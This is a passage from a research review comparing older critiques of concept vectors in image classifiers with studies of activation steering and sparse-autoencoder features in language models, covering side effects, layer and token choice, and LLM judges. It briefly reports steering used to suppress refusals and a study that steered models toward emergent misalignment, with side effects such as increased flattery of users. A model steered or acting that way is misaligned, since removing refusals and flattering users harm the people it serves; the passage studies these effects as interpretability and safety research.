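If a vector named after one concept also carries others, adding it should change more than the intended behaviour. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) showed this in an early test of 29 SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to discussions of gender bias, and raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10 percent and its age bias score by 13 percent. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a feature for immigration increased it by only 3.9 percent. The researchers had named the features after the texts that activated them, and they note that this doesn't guarantee a matching effect on the output. Some broad effects were welcome, since two features, for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine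 categories of one test.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects more systematically in *SteeringSafety*, earlier titled *SteeringControl*. They used five methods to make three models refuse less, make things up less or show less bias, and then measured other behaviours related to safety. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user and favouring particular brands, got worse by up to 76 percent. Suppressing refusals lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26 percent. Steering against made-up answers shifted the models' political views by up to 25 percent to the right or 28 percent to the left. These are the extremes from many combinations of model, method and target, so they are a poor guide to the typical case.

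Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about typical cases in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They defined 67 behaviours, such as conciseness and disclosing uncertainty, and computed difference-of-means vectors in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They tested each vector that reliably changed its own behaviour at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33 to 50 percent of the pairs they tested, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points.

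Some of these effects are not really faults in the vector, because a model that explains more will be less concise however good its vector is. A single pattern, in which answers become either more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64 percent of the variation. But roughly half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed this pattern.

Nicolson and colleagues recommended comparing the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting any scores. Steering researchers similarly take a low cosine similarity between a steering vector and another behaviour's vector as a sign that steering will not affect that behaviour. Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23 percent. Similarity to the refusal vector did not correlate positively with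 the effect on refusals, so a low value does not indicate that a vector is safe.

One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. For example, the vectors for thoroughness and uncertainty could be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and later layers could determine thoroughness with the weights (1, −1) and uncertainty with the weights (1, 1). Adding the thoroughness vector would then raise uncertainty by 1, but adding the uncertainty vector would change thoroughness by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Each vector would still raise its own behaviour, by 1 and 1.4 respectively. Among the measured pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26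 percent.

The objection about entanglement therefore holds for language models too, but the results cast doubt on comparing vectors as a remedy. The comparison may still reveal that two concept sets overlap, which was Nicolson and colleagues' purpose. To learn what steering will do, researchers have to measure its effects, and most have measured only a few. Goyal and Daumé distinguish damage to fluency and unrelated abilities, damage to behaviours closely related to the target, and damage that appears only when the inputs change. AxBench checks only fluency and whether the answer follows the instruction, so it covers only part of the first kind. Aggregate scores can also hide damage. According to *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, they hid the fact that steering against stereotypes in fine-tuned models mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

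### Layers, pictures and tokens

The choice of layer matters for steering too. In vision, the worry was that two layers could give opposite answers about the same class, and a TCAV user has no way to know which is right. In language models, a vector typically works in some layers and does little in others, but researchers know which result they want, so they can test which layer works best. Siu and colleagues, for example, searched from a quarter to four-fifths of the way through each model and kept the layer and strength that worked best on validation data.

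Layer choice can still distort comparisons. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* uses layer 20 for most methods in both Gemma models, which is 77 percent of the way through the smaller model and 48 percent through the larger. With 24 examples per concept, the difference of means improved the score by 0.21 on the larger model and 0.03 on the smaller. Model size or relative layer depth could explain the difference.

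Nicolson and colleagues also proved that a step along a vector in one layer almost never corresponds exactly to a fixed step in a later one. Ong and colleagues' forecasting method relies on an approximate correspondence. They fitted a linear map, W, that predicts the activation four or five layers later from the activation at the steered layer, using only ordinary, unsteered text. Their forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

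Wvᵢ · rⱼ

where vᵢ is the steering vector and rⱼ is a linear probe for behaviour j in the later layer. For the tenth of side effects with the largest forecasts, the method predicted the direction correctly 68 to 78 percent of the time. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50 to 58 percent of the time. Replacing Wvᵢ with the real change in activation improved the forecasts only modestly, if at all, so most of the remaining error came from the probes. The lack of an exact correspondence seems to matter little over such a short distance, though these results don't show what happens over 20 layers.

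The objection about position applies less directly to language models. A CAV for an image classifier can represent "stripes on the left" because it has separate weights for every part of the picture. Most steering vectors have a single set of numbers, which researchers add to whichever tokens they choose, so the vector can't favour the start of a sentence in the same way. Turner and colleagues' vectors are an exception because they differ from token to token. For language models, the main question is which token's activation to record, a choice that greatly affected how many concepts Davarmanesh and colleagues could steer.

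Braun suggests that such differences arise because the model is predicting the answer letter just before it appears, but at the letter itself is already predicting what comes next. Vectors recorded at these two points had quite different directions. Choosing between the points is more like choosing a layer than changing where the stripes are in a picture, because the researcher is choosing a stage of the model's computation. The vision critics therefore did not really predict this problem.

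The choice of tokens to change can also affect comparisons between methods. In Siu and colleagues' benchmark, Panickssery's method changes only the tokens after the instruction, while the other four change all of them, so part of any difference in results may come from this choice.

### Choosing concepts or discovering them

Adebayo and colleagues showed that TCAV users won't find the hospital tag unless they think to look for it. Steering vectors have the same limitation, because someone has to name a concept such as "honesty" before collecting examples of it. In vision, Ghorbani and colleagues addressed this with ACE, which groups pieces of pictures from one class. SAEs do something comparable on a much larger scale. The one Anthropic used learned millions of features without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. With both methods, people name the groups or features afterwards and can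 get the names wrong, as the immigration feature shows.

Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. This would explain why SAEs can look disappointing in one study and useful in another. A researcher who knows the concept can write labelled examples, and a difference of means or a trained vector uses those labels directly. An SAE is trained without the labels, so it may have no feature that matches the concept. But the methods that need labels can't be used to find a concept nobody knows yet. AxBench's results fit the argument about known concepts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) likewise reports that steering with SAEs hasn't shown a clear advantage in comparable settings.

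Jørgensen and Hansen's success with SAE features doesn't refute this, because they chose their concepts from what the SAE had already found.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is a better counterexample because it uses discovered features to change a behaviour the researchers already cared about. They started with the 1,000 features that had the largest differences in activation, steered with each one, and kept the 40 that most strongly produced the misbehaviour. For each of these, they used the highest strength that left no more than 10 percent of the answers incoherent. They also subtracted features from a misaligned model. Selecting features by their effects rather than their descriptions avoids the mismatch that Anthropic described. Acting on a feature can evidently work once someone has found the right one, so Peng and colleagues' distinction is best read as advice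 about where to start.

This only partly answers the vision critics. The researchers already knew about the misbehaviour, so they could sort the features by how strongly each one produced it. The engineer in Adebayo and colleagues' study saw only a network that seemed to work. An SAE would give that engineer a long list of features, possibly including one for the hospital tag, but the engineer would still have to recognise the tag as a problem.

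### Problems the vision critics didn't raise

Steering moves many inputs the wrong way, a failure with no real counterpart in TCAV, which has no intended direction. With each of the seven kinds of prompt Braun tried, between 29 and 43 percent of the questions moved the wrong way. Braun had hoped that prompts that bring out the behaviour more strongly would help.

Steering at high strengths also damages the text. TCAV takes an infinitesimal step and generates nothing, so its critics had no reason to consider this problem. Anthropic tested 29 features at strengths from −20 to 20. For all of them, accuracy on general-knowledge questions held up between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

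The safe range of steering strengths may be narrower in use than in testing. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compared English prompts with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. On the smaller Gemma model, steering with the difference of means expressed the concept about as strongly in the other languages as in English, but the loss of relevance to the user's instruction grew from 0.27 to 0.61 points and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58, both on scales from 0 to 2. With prompting, the loss of relevance grew from 0.11 to 0.20 and the loss of fluency stayed below 0.02. A developer who chose the steering strength using English prompts could therefore miss most of the damage in other languages.

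The third new problem is the use of language models as judges. Wu and colleagues compared AxBench's judge with five people, who each rated 30 answers. The judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with one another (correlations of 0.58 and 0.57), but the people didn't agree very closely. Averaging over thousands of answers reduces random disagreement but doesn't remove a bias that affects every rating.

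Ong and colleagues had a second language model rescore some of their answers, and the two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.93. But human raters who didn't know how the answers were produced matched the first model's ordering for only 4 of 15 prominent behaviours. Agreement between two models is weak evidence that either agrees with people. The problem may be worse when the model that does the scoring also writes the examples that define the concept. In Zhao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o wrote the reviews that defined "joyful" and then rated how joyful the steered reviews were.

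### Cited or rediscovered

Few of these researchers present their results as a continuation of the vision criticism. Zhao and colleagues come closest, since they cite the TCAV paper and start from the complaint that a concept vector changes with its data and training, but they cite neither Ramaswamy nor Nicolson. Ong and colleagues cite none of these three papers, although they test a check much like the one Nicolson recommended. Siu and colleagues introduce "entanglement" as their own term for side effects between behaviours. Nicolson and colleagues had already used the word differently, for overlap between CAVs, which may cause such side effects.

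*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) cites the earlier criticism that CAVs change from layer to layer and can mix several concepts. But the survey discusses CAVs as related work and adds that researchers haven't applied them extensively to language models. Anyone who adds a linear probe's weights to a language model's activations is steering with a CAV, so the same problems apply, though a reader of the survey could easily conclude that they belong to a different method.

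Ong and colleagues made this rediscovery without trying to confirm a result about striped triangles, so their evidence is more independent than a deliberate replication would have been.

| Objection to CAVs | Evidence from language models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Different examples give different vectors | Cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86 between kinds of prompt | Confirmed, though average steering changes little |
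| A vector carries other concepts | 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour | Confirmed; comparing vectors predicts them poorly |
| Layers disagree | Steering works in some layers and not in others | Partly confirmed |
| A vector depends on position in the picture | Results depend on which token researchers record | Only a loose resemblance |
| Users test only the concepts they think of | SAEs find others, but someone must recognise the important ones | Weakened |
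| Small changes to the examples can manipulate a vector | None in these studies | Not addressed |
| Concepts can be harder to learn than the classes they explain | None in these studies | Not addressed |
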